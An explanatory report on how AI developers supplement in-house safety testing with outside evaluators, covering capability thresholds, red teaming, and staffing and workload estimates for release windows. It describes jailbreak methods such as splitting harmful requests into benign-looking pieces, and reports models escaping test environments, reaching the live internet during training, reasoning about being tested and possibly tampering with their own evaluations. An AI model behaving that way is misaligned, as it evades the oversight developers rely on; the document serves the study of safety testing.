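# Using outside evaluators to supplement in-house AI safety testing teams

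## What in-house teams test and who helps them from outside

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test each new model for safety before releasing it. They check whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems, and whether people can get past its safeguards. In-house teams, made up of the developer's own salaried staff, do most of this work. Outside evaluators do the rest, by testing the model themselves or reviewing the tests that staff have run. They are people or organisations that the developer does not employ, though it may pay them.

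The main public record of this work is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations itself and used input from outsiders in its risk findings and launch decision.

An evaluation is a structured test made up of a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them and a rule for scoring the output. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so developers guard them closely. Outsiders mostly send queries to a copy on the developer's servers (black-box access). Fuller access lets them see or adjust some of the internals (grey-box) or examine and alter all of them (white-box). Most safety tests must fit into the release window, the period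 from when a model is nearly final to when it is released.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of leading developers, describes a two-stage process. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of skill at which it could contribute to severe harm. If it has, they add protections, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

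### A capability test, from threat to decision

Capability testing starts from a particular harm. Anthropic defines a level, CB-1, at which a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can safely test this directly, so the company uses stand-ins. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic also developed two longer tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, in which the model must plan from end to end how someone would acquire a dangerous pathogen.

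Human experts averaged 0.221 on the virology test, and Anthropic counts a model as notable if it matches that average. On the longer tasks, it sets the threshold at 0.80.

The team then chooses which version of the model to test. A finished model refuses many dangerous questions, and evaluators can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores from an earlier helpful-only model, which was trained to answer any request, including harmful ones.

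Even a willing model may underperform, so testers try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques. Testers reword prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on the subject, bypass its safeguards and build software around it. That software, together with the prompts, tools and memory the model uses during a test, is called the harness, or scaffolding in the institute's terms. A low score may only mean that the harness was poor. Testers who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score overstate the model's ability, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

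Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test, more than two and a half times the experts' average, and 0.81 and 0.87 on the longer tasks. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1, and treated it as though it had. The company therefore used filters that screen conversations in real time, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report flaws, and security against theft of the weights. It then released the model to the public as Fable 5.1 and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, which has some of the filters relaxed.

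Crossing a threshold changed the terms of release but did not prevent it. In November 2026, OpenAI also released two models that had crossed a threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that both models met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and its statement that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

By the time Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5.1, the virology test was of little further use for classification. Two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, had scored 0.55 and 0.59 on it, and the company was already treating previous models as CB-1. Anthropic still had to determine whether Mythos 5.1 reached CB-2, meaning that it could stand in for the few specialists able to design a new weapon. This required problems that no model could have seen in training, so Anthropic went to the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics.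 Dyno had an exercise built on unpublished RNA sequences, results from 57 skilled people who had attempted it since 2018, and staff to grade the model's answers by the same rubric. Mythos 5.1 outscored at least three-quarters of those people. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2, largely because expert reviewers found that it rarely had original ideas and made errors that only a specialist would catch.

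### A safeguard test

Fable 5.1's filters against computer crime work in two steps. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cyber work. A second model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. Testers check the filters by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. A technique that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

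Anthropic begins with its own automated attacker, a helpful-only model that can call the protected model up to 400 times, is told when the filters block it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, inside a sealed environment, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it.

The company then contracted outside red teamers. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks, but found no jailbreak that worked across tasks and no task in which Fable 5.1 alone produced a complete working attack.

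Anthropic reviewed the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did in each session. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw, which the company's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had divided the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack. In the remaining four, the testers got one only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic said it expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable's help. That would make the four partial successes almost insignificant, but a comparison run would have been stronger evidence than an expectation.

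Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity, which it defines as one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, effective on many tasks, and available on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. It then released Fable 5.1 with broad filters, accepting that they would block some harmless work.

Safeguard tests and capability tests need different versions of the same model. Red teamers who attack safeguards need the protections switched on, as they will be for users. To measure cyber capabilities, Anthropic used a reduced-safeguard model, which has some protections, such as misuse filters, switched off.

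### Three reasons to bring in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessment by its purpose.

In confirmation, an outside assessor checks whether the developer's own tests and conclusions are sound. The assessor may rerun selected tests, examine whether a test measures what it is supposed to, or trace the whole argument from results to release decision. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example involving gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate the worst that a malicious user might do. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI instead asked outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the retraining process in response, and published which recommendations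 it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

The Forum calls its second function "robustness", though a plainer name is independent testing, since the evaluator examines the model with methods it chooses. Gray Swan, a security company, did this for Fable 5.1 by running its own automated attacker on tasks it had written. It got useful information from the model on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

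Supplementation adds capacity or expertise to the developer's own assessment. The Forum describes it as designing a bespoke assessment in a specialised field or "increasing capacity during periods of intensive testing". A team without a virologist needs expertise that longer hours won't provide, while a team with four virologists and only two weeks may just need more people. The Forum says specialist expertise is the most common form of supplementation, and its chapter on the subject covers expertise and borrowed methods almost entirely. For a manager who is short of staff, the chapter contains little beyond advice to define the scope clearly and keep communication open.

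Real engagements fall into more than one of these categories. The Forum classifies attacks on safeguards under robustness, but Trajectory Labs' contract work, on tasks that Anthropic had already used for earlier models, was also a way of buying extra hours. Whether such hired testers count as independent is a separate question from whether their work is useful.

### The kinds of outside evaluator

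| Kind | Recent example | Who usually pays | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual subject experts | Biology and chemistry panel for Mythos 5.1 | The developer | Ratings and written judgements |
| Test-builders and human comparison subjects | Dyno Therapeutics and its 57 participants | The developer | Tasks, human scores, grading |
| Specialist testing organisations | Irregular, SecureBio, Trajectory Labs | The developer | Test results, attempted attacks and their transcripts |
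| Non-profit research groups | METR | Varies; some refuse payment | A written assessment, often public |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI | The state | Findings before release; the government also learns from them |

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in the form of fees, free use of its models or other subsidies. Some assessors decline it on principle. Payment never depends on the result of the assessment.

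Individual experts can make judgements that automated tests cannot. For Mythos 5.1, they developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its uplift, the extra ability it gave them, from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model provides information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model about level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters and such varied ratings, the written comments are probably more useful than the average. OpenAI runs similar sessions, in which experts also estimate how much the model would help a novice. Developers also use less specialised workers, as Anthropic does when it hires crowd workers through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

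Test-builders may design exercises as well as question sets. Frontier Design Group, working with Anthropic, paired five PhD biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant-disease specialists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others', which suggests that the model had closed much of the gap in expertise. However, the exercise involved only five teams and a defensive task.

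Setting up the human comparison group, whose scores form the baseline, requires as much care as writing the questions. The AI Security Institute says a designer must decide how expert the participants should be, how long they get, whether they may use the internet, and how to motivate them to try hard.

Specialist testing organisations focus on one field or method. Irregular, for instance, assessed GPT-5's offensive cyber skills and published its own report after OpenAI reviewed it for confidentiality and accuracy.

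METR, a non-profit that studies how well models work on their own, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran three tasks of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate cutting-edge AI research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it had not set out to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its agreement with the company's conclusion supports that conclusion but does not confirm it in the Forum's sense.

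Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. Groups that do this work benefit from seeing the model's written intermediate reasoning (its reasoning trace, or chain of thought). OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to these traces for GPT-5, because a trace may reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) that isn't visible in the final answer.

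Government institutes can draw on secret information about weapons and attackers that companies lack. The UK institute tests for misuse, autonomous behaviour and weak safeguards, among other things. Its early plan had three tiers: automated tests that took a few days, fuller testing with some manual probing over one to two weeks, and expert red teaming or human trials that could last several weeks. To save time, its staff wrote and approved their test designs, and drafts of the results report, before they received a model. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works with OpenAI.

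### From GPT-4 to the arrangements of 2026

OpenAI dates its work with outside testers to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. The UK institute began building its team that November, and in roughly its first year it published results on four large language models and ran several pre-release tests. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI coordinated outside tests of autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. By 2026 most large releases used several kinds of evaluator, but the mix changed from release to release. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research. That same month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with help from METR, Dyno and contracted red teamers but reportedly without the UK institute, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds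 access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern within the British government, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Two months later, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) listed the institute, METR and Frontier Design among those who tested the next model before its release.

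## Estimating the workload and the shortfall

A safety team can have spare hours in most weeks and still be badly short of time before a release, because much of the testing has to wait for a near-final model. A manager deciding how much outside help to buy needs to estimate the hours of testing that will fall just before the release, and add the staff time that the outside evaluators will take up.

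### Why the work comes in peaks

Releases now follow one another quickly. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on February 17, 2026, less than two weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 followed on May 28 and September 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks later, on November 9. The company released several other models in the same period.

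Developers need to test a late version of a model even if they have tested an early one. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and then the final release candidate. Some snapshots were helpful-only and others had full safety training. Some did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work, so the company counted the highest score any of them reached. This approach is cautious, but it multiplies the number of test runs.

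Fixing a model adds rounds of testing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the release decision. Testing can also contain errors. Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled as done without extended reasoning had used it, because a default setting had changed, so Anthropic had to report corrected results in the card for Fable 5.1.

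A scoring fault can take less work to fix. Some weeks after releasing Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found that the model had reached nine more answers on a web-research test by unintended means. It marked them wrong instead of rerunning the test, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

### Counting the hours

The hours for one test are roughly:

set-up + rounds × (running + review)

Set-up covers writing or adapting the tasks and getting the harness to work. Running covers the staff time spent on each round, which may be far less than the elapsed time. An automated test that runs overnight may take perhaps half an hour of staff time. Review covers reading transcripts and checking scores. The workload is the total staff time for set-up, running and review across all tests.

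Reviewing transcripts is the easiest part of the work to underestimate. Anthropic's sandbox test for Mythos 5.2 checked whether the model would reach outside a deliberately weakened test environment. The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, according to Help Net Security. Reading one transcript per scenario at five minutes each would take 150 hours. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 looked for lying, cheating and other unintended behaviour, and generated tens of thousands of transcripts. At the same pace, reading 20,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours. Anthropic's experts read hundreds and used models to help with the rest, and the company says the effort took "many person-days of expert time".

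Exercises with human participants are hard to shorten. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results from two such exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Each had 16 participants and a 16-hour limit. If everyone used the full time, the participants put in 512 hours across both exercises, and graders then had to judge their reports.

An invented team might arrive at this estimate for a four-week release window:

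| Work | Set-up (hours) | Rounds | Running per round | Review per round | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | 60 | 4 | 15 | 10 | 160 |
| Long tasks for AI agents | 200 | 3 | 60 | 100 | 680 |
| Red teaming of safeguards | 80 | 3 | 120 | 60 | 620 |
| Exercise with outside experts | 120 | 1 | 40 | 80 | 240 |
| Reports and dealings with outside evaluators | – | – | – | – | 300 |
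| All work | | | | | 2,000 |

Ten staff who can each give 30 hours a week to testing have 1,200 hours in four weeks. The team is 800 hours short.

A modest error in the workload estimate causes a much larger percentage error in the shortfall. If the agent tasks and the red teaming each need one more round after a fix, the workload rises by 340 hours, or 17%, but the shortfall rises by more than 40%. It makes sense to estimate the number of rounds from past releases, since most planners probably assume the first fix will work.

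A yearly or quarterly average would hide the shortfall. If this team's company releases a model every ten weeks, the ten staff have 3,000 hours per cycle for 2,000 hours of release testing. They run short only because so much of the testing falls in the same four weeks. Moving all 460 hours of set-up to the weeks before the window would cut the shortfall to 340 hours with no outside help. The UK institute does something like this when it writes its test designs before it receives a model.

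The team also has to count hours separately for each skill. If the expert exercise needs a biologist for all 240 hours and the team's only biologist has 120 available, the team is short 120 hours of biologist time, even if it has enough hours in total.

### Why delay climbs before the team is full

Having just enough hours isn't comfortable either. Jobs arrive irregularly, and some take much longer than planned. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a way to estimate the delay. Under a formula that John Kingman published in 1961, the average time a job waits before anyone starts on it is approximately:

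wait ≈ u/(1 − u) × (a² + s²)/2 × t

Here t is the average time a job takes, and u is the share of capacity in use. The variable a measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and s measures how irregular the lengths of the jobs are. Each is a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) divided by the average.

The first factor rises steeply as use nears capacity. It is 1 when half the capacity is in use, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Suppose a job takes one day on average and the middle factor equals 1. The average job then waits four days at 80% use and 19 days at 95%, so increasing the load by less than a fifth makes the wait almost five times as long.

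A team can shorten the wait without adding people by reducing the middle factor. Repeat tests after fixes tend to arrive in clumps and without warning. Scheduling these tests and splitting very long jobs into pieces of similar length reduce a and s. Halving the middle factor halves the wait at any load.

Kingman's formula describes a single line of work over a long period, so a ten-person team in a four-week window will not match its figures exactly. It also doesn't apply once u reaches 100%. The example team has 2,000 hours of work and 1,200 hours of capacity, so its backlog will keep growing until the team drops some tests or the company delays the release. Once the team has covered the shortfall, the formula becomes useful for deciding how much spare capacity to buy.

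### How many contractors fill the gap

Suppose the team brings in contractors who each work 35 hours a week. Each contractor spends the first week learning the tests and tools, which takes 10 hours of staff time, and then needs 4 hours of supervision a week.

A contractor hired when the window opens has three productive weeks. The net gain per contractor is 3 × 35 − 10 − 3 × 4 = 83 hours. Dividing 800 by 83 gives 9.6, so the team needs ten contractors.

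If the training happens before the window, each contractor has four productive weeks and staff spend time only on supervision, so each contractor adds a net 4 × 35 − 4 × 4 = 124 hours. Seven contractors are then enough. The training still takes ten hours of staff time per contractor, but in a week when staff have the time. Developers that keep a standing roster of trained people get this benefit at every release.

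Hiring contractors late works very badly. A contractor who starts in the second week adds a net 52 hours, and one who starts in the third week adds 21. To cover the shortfall, the team would need 16 contractors starting in the second week or 39 starting in the third. Training 39 people would take 390 staff hours in a week when the staff have only 300. Each contractor who starts in the last week adds ten hours to the shortfall.

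Even with seven trained contractors, the team would have only 2,068 hours of capacity for 2,000 hours of work. It would be using about 97% of its capacity, and one more round of the agent tasks would not fit. To stay at or below 80%, the team would need eleven contractors. Whether the four extra contractors are worth their pay depends on how much a delayed release or a skipped test would cost the company.

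### The staff time that outside evaluations consume

An outside organisation with its own managers may not need weekly supervision, but it takes staff time in other ways. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that deeper access to a model requires technical, legal and physical safeguards, which someone has to put in place. A company may have nobody with the experience to do this, or its experienced people may have no time. Longer evaluations also need longer oversight. If one lasts 20 business days, the model may change so much that the version tested is too different from the one released.

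As remedies, Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards, which would leave less to negotiate each time, and a dedicated liaison, who could handle communication and coordinate the work. That work would still take time, but a liaison can keep the people running the tests from having to answer every question.

Answering outside evaluators' questions can take the in-house team a lot of work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had to supply most of the material that METR's assessment relied on. The team also needs time to deal with what evaluators find. When another partner saw that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment, the partner searched earlier runs for the same behaviour, and Anthropic had to judge how serious it was and write it up.

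Time spent on a real problem is worthwhile, but an evaluation like METR's still adds to the developer's workload in the release window. A manager should include it in the workload estimate for that period. Contractors who take over planned tests count as capacity. A plan that counts every outside evaluator as extra capacity will underestimate the shortfall.

### Why evaluators may be busy at the same time

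An evaluator that serves several developers can cover them all with one pool of staff. This is efficient as long as the developers are busy at different times.

Suppose four developers each send an evaluator an average of 100 hours of work a week, with a standard deviation of 40. The total averages 400. If the four loads are unrelated, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) simply add up:

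4 × 40² = 6,400, so the total has a standard deviation of 80.

A busy week at one developer is often a quiet week at another. Now suppose instead that the loads rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means in perfect step. Each of the four loads is paired with three others, which adds twelve terms:

4 × 40² + 12 × 0.8 × 40² = 21,760, so the standard deviation is about 148.

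Pooling loses almost all of its advantage at a correlation of 0.8, because the standard deviation of the combined load is then close to the 160 hours it would be with perfect correlation. If the loads follow a bell curve, an evaluator with 560 hours of weekly capacity would be overloaded about one week in 44 when the loads are unrelated and about one week in seven when their correlation is 0.8.

The 0.8 is invented, but real loads are clearly related. Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models in September 2026 and again in November. Political pressure also affects every developer at once. NPR reported in September that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA had signed a document pledging, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic had already said they were expanding such work after a series of incidents.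 The supply of evaluators was already small in 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments.

METR's 2026 calendar gives an idea of how the work accumulates. In March, METR published the results of a three-week attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring. It followed with a review of part of Anthropic's risk report in May and a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists broader risk assessments from February to March and from August to October. The later one probably overlapped with METR's ten days of work on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1.

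By July 2026, some testers were complaining in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they got days with a model where they used to get weeks, and many had to share one usage-limited connection. They also said that larger tests were using so much computing power that good security benchmarks were becoming too expensive to build.

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a client that wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company dismissed the concern and told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

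Labour looks cheap beside that. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled work on speeding up AI training. At that rate, the seven trained contractors in the invented example would cost $147,000 for the whole window, about the price of two unpublished flaws. In the same METR study, AI models could spend up to $10,000 on a single task. Longer tasks also take more human work to build. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind its original measure of AI ability took human contractors eight hours or less, so METR now has to build longer ones.

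Some evaluators want testing to start during training. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a smart model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. His reason is safety, but earlier testing would also spread out the work. As long as most outside testing is tied to releases, a developer choosing an evaluator should ask what other work it has booked around the developer's release date, since a large staff helps less if another developer has already reserved it.

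### Hiring, contractors and automation

The example team could also close its gap by hiring seven permanent employees, who at 30 hours a week would each contribute 120 hours to the window. It would need the same number of trained contractors, but the company would have to pay the employees all year. With a release every ten weeks, the resulting team of 17 would have 5,100 staff hours per release cycle for 2,000 hours of release testing.

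This can still be sensible if there is enough to do between releases, and there often is, because tests become too easy as models improve. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. Skipping them saved time in the window, but someone has to build replacements, and people who know the harness well are good candidates. Contractors suit work that recurs only at releases. They also suit rare specialisms, since outside experts spare a developer from "maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain", as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

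Automation is the third option, and developers have relied on it for some time. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI cited gains from automated testing when it cut the testing period to days for its o3 model in 2025, from six months for GPT-4. In 2026, AI agents also did much of the work around the tests. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a model with bad aims could tamper with the tests meant to measure it. It judged the risk small in this case, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A review, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, objected that most of the card was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

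By September, Anthropic was also using models to check the write-up. It gave Mythos 5, an earlier model than the one under test, access to internal discussions and asked whether a draft of the alignment assessment was fair. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate but listed some omissions, which Anthropic published along with its replies.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's layers of automated review. Probes screen first, then reviewer models examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. If they find something that may need intervention, the system alerts a person. In September, a model in training exploited a network error to reach the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes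 later. Few human reviewers could keep up that pace across every training run and evaluation.

Smaller organisations can borrow some of this. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) announces the free release of Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale. At least one government unit was to use it.

People still do much of the work. They read samples of transcripts, respond to alerts, grade open-ended reports and decide what a result means for the release. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November that OpenAI still paired automated tests with expert review and Google DeepMind still used specialist teams for manual red teaming.

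There are good reasons to keep outside evaluators. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, according to Anthropic. The company's automated audit also had thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal evaluations, caught the incidents that worried the company most that summer. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for bad behaviour, but their results depend on their access and resources and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

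In the invented example, staff spend 520 hours reviewing the question sets, agent tasks and red teaming. If AI reviewers took over four-fifths of that, the team would save 416 hours, minus the time spent checking the reviewers. Together with early set-up, that would reduce the work in the window to 1,124 hours, just within the 1,200 that the ten staff have. On paper, the team would need no contractors, but it would still have only one biologist, and because it would be working at 94% of capacity, a single extra round of red teaming would put it over the limit.

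## Choosing which work to send out

A manager whose team is 800 hours short has to look for jobs that outsiders can do with little help and that staff can check quickly. This rules out tests that run on software only the staff understand, and tests whose results take nearly as long to check as to produce.

### What outsiders can do

| Job | Knowledge of the developer's systems | Access | Cost of checking the output | Common failure |
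|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning existing tests | High | The same model version, harness, prompts and scoring rules | Low: staff compare a sample of scores | A small difference in set-up changes the score |
| Building new tasks | Low | Often none | High: another expert has to try each task | Tasks are ambiguous, or the answers are online |
| Supplying human comparison scores | None | None | Moderate | Too few people, or the wrong ones |
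| Reading transcripts | Moderate | Transcripts and the developer's policies | Moderate: a second person reads a sample | Readers misjudge what the policy allows |
| Probing the model as subject experts | Low | Usually a helpful-only model | High: only another expert can judge it | A few opinions carry too much weight |
| Attacking safeguards | Low to moderate | The model with its protections on | Low per report, but there may be hundreds | Many reports are duplicates or harmless |
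| Reviewing methods | High, but documents can supply it | Plans, data descriptions and results | Low | Reviewers miss errors in how staff ran the tests |

Outside evaluators need a lot of help from in-house staff to rerun a test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they need a nearly identical model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to provide. More commonly, outside evaluators rerun only the tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold.

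An outsider may also get no warning that the model has changed. This happened to SecureBio while it was testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Partway through, the product began answering after one short step of about 15 seconds instead of a long series of searches. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card, the product's scores on parts of two biology tests fell below those of an older model, o3.

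Task-builders need almost no knowledge of the developer's systems, so they can start months before a release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then introduced errors and wrote questions about the failed results. They submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52 after the experts had checked one another's work. A manager who commissions a test like this should expect to pay for about twice as many tasks as it will contain. Newer tests also call for narrower skills, such as distinguishing proteins that bind to a target from variants that don't (OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind 5.5* system card).

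OpenAI set the threshold for TroubleshootingBench at 36.4%, the 80th percentile score among 12 PhD scientists. In a group that small, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so replacing one or two scientists could change it. The threshold also depends on the statistic used. On ProtocolQA, an older test of the same skill, 19 scientists had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model scoring 48% would beat the median but not the consensus. Wallace and colleagues describe the same 54% as the 80th percentile, so it is unclear what a model has to beat. Comparison scores can also go out of date, as when SecureBio tested a pre-release model that outscored every human expert on its virology test.

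People who read transcripts can notice things that an automated monitor wasn't set up to look for. When METR tested GPT-5, its monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, METR's staff then read some of the transcripts and found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the test. Deciding whether a transcript breaks the developer's policy takes inside knowledge, so the developer's staff usually have to make the final decision, as Anthropic did with Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks.

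Attacks on safeguards can produce hundreds of reports. Before the release of GPT-5, people on a platform run by Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons and submitted 277 reports. OpenAI sorted these into six types and checked ten examples of each, which reduced the reading by more than three-quarters. Its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors.

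Attackers do better with inside information. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the UK institute its policy text and the reasoning traces of the models that monitor conversations. Over four rounds of testing and fixes, the institute found seven universal attacks, which are techniques that work across many requests, and OpenAI fixed all of them.

### Questions for dividing the work

A manager can ask these questions about each job, in this order:

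1. Would any plausible result change a decision? If not, drop the job or leave it until after the release.
2. Does the in-house team know enough to do it? If not, outsiders have to do the expert part, however many hours the staff have free.
3. Does it need the weights, the training software or anything else the developer won't share? If so, staff keep that part, and outsiders can review the plan or test the result.
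4. Will outsiders save more staff time than they take up? If not, keep the job, unless it will recur often enough to repay the set-up.
5. Can staff check the result for much less than it would cost to produce? If not, share the job. Two outsiders can do the same portion separately, or staff can do a sample themselves.
6. Could the release decision go ahead if the outsiders finished late or did poor work? If not, keep someone on staff who can finish the job.

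A job that raises no problem on any of the six points can be sent out in full. Staff time comes fourth because saving it can't make up for the lack of a needed expert and doesn't justify giving outside evaluators the model's weights.

A hypothetical developer has run a standard cyber suite of 200 automated hacking tasks on its last five models. The result feeds into a threshold decision, the staff know the suite well, and an outside firm would only have to query the model. The difficulty comes at question 4. Running the suite in-house would take staff 20 hours for each of three rounds, or 60 hours in total. An outside firm would need 50 hours of their help to get the harness working and 5 more per round, or 65 hours in total. At the next release, with the harness already working, three rounds would take only 15 hours of staff help. The team should keep the suite in-house for now and, if it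 expects to be short of staff time again, train the firm between releases.

The developer could instead pay a firm to run the firm's own tests, which takes much less set-up. Pattern Labs, a security company, did this for GPT-5, which solved 17 of the company's 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. But if the developer's threshold refers to its own test suite, it would still have to run that suite.

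Question 2 is the deciding one for a biology expert panel, which has to come from outside. Suppose eight biologists each spend four hours with a helpful-only model. The team's only biologist could supply those 32 hours in about a week, but would still be giving one person's opinion. Checking the panel's work is harder, because most of the staff can't tell whether a rating is right. The in-house biologist should therefore write the scenarios, give some of them to two experts separately, and read all the comments.

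Large-scale adversarial fine-tuning, the worst-case retraining that OpenAI did with gpt-oss, requires the model's weights, the training software and a great deal of computing power, so under question 3 the training stays in-house. Outsiders can review the plan before the developer pays for the computing, and can test the retrained model over a controlled connection.

### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI divided the work roughly this way for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's benchmarks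 and trailed it on the others. The hacking version did no better than o3. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was below the threshold too.

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and results from another model it had retrained for the same purpose. They also had an hour to question the research team.

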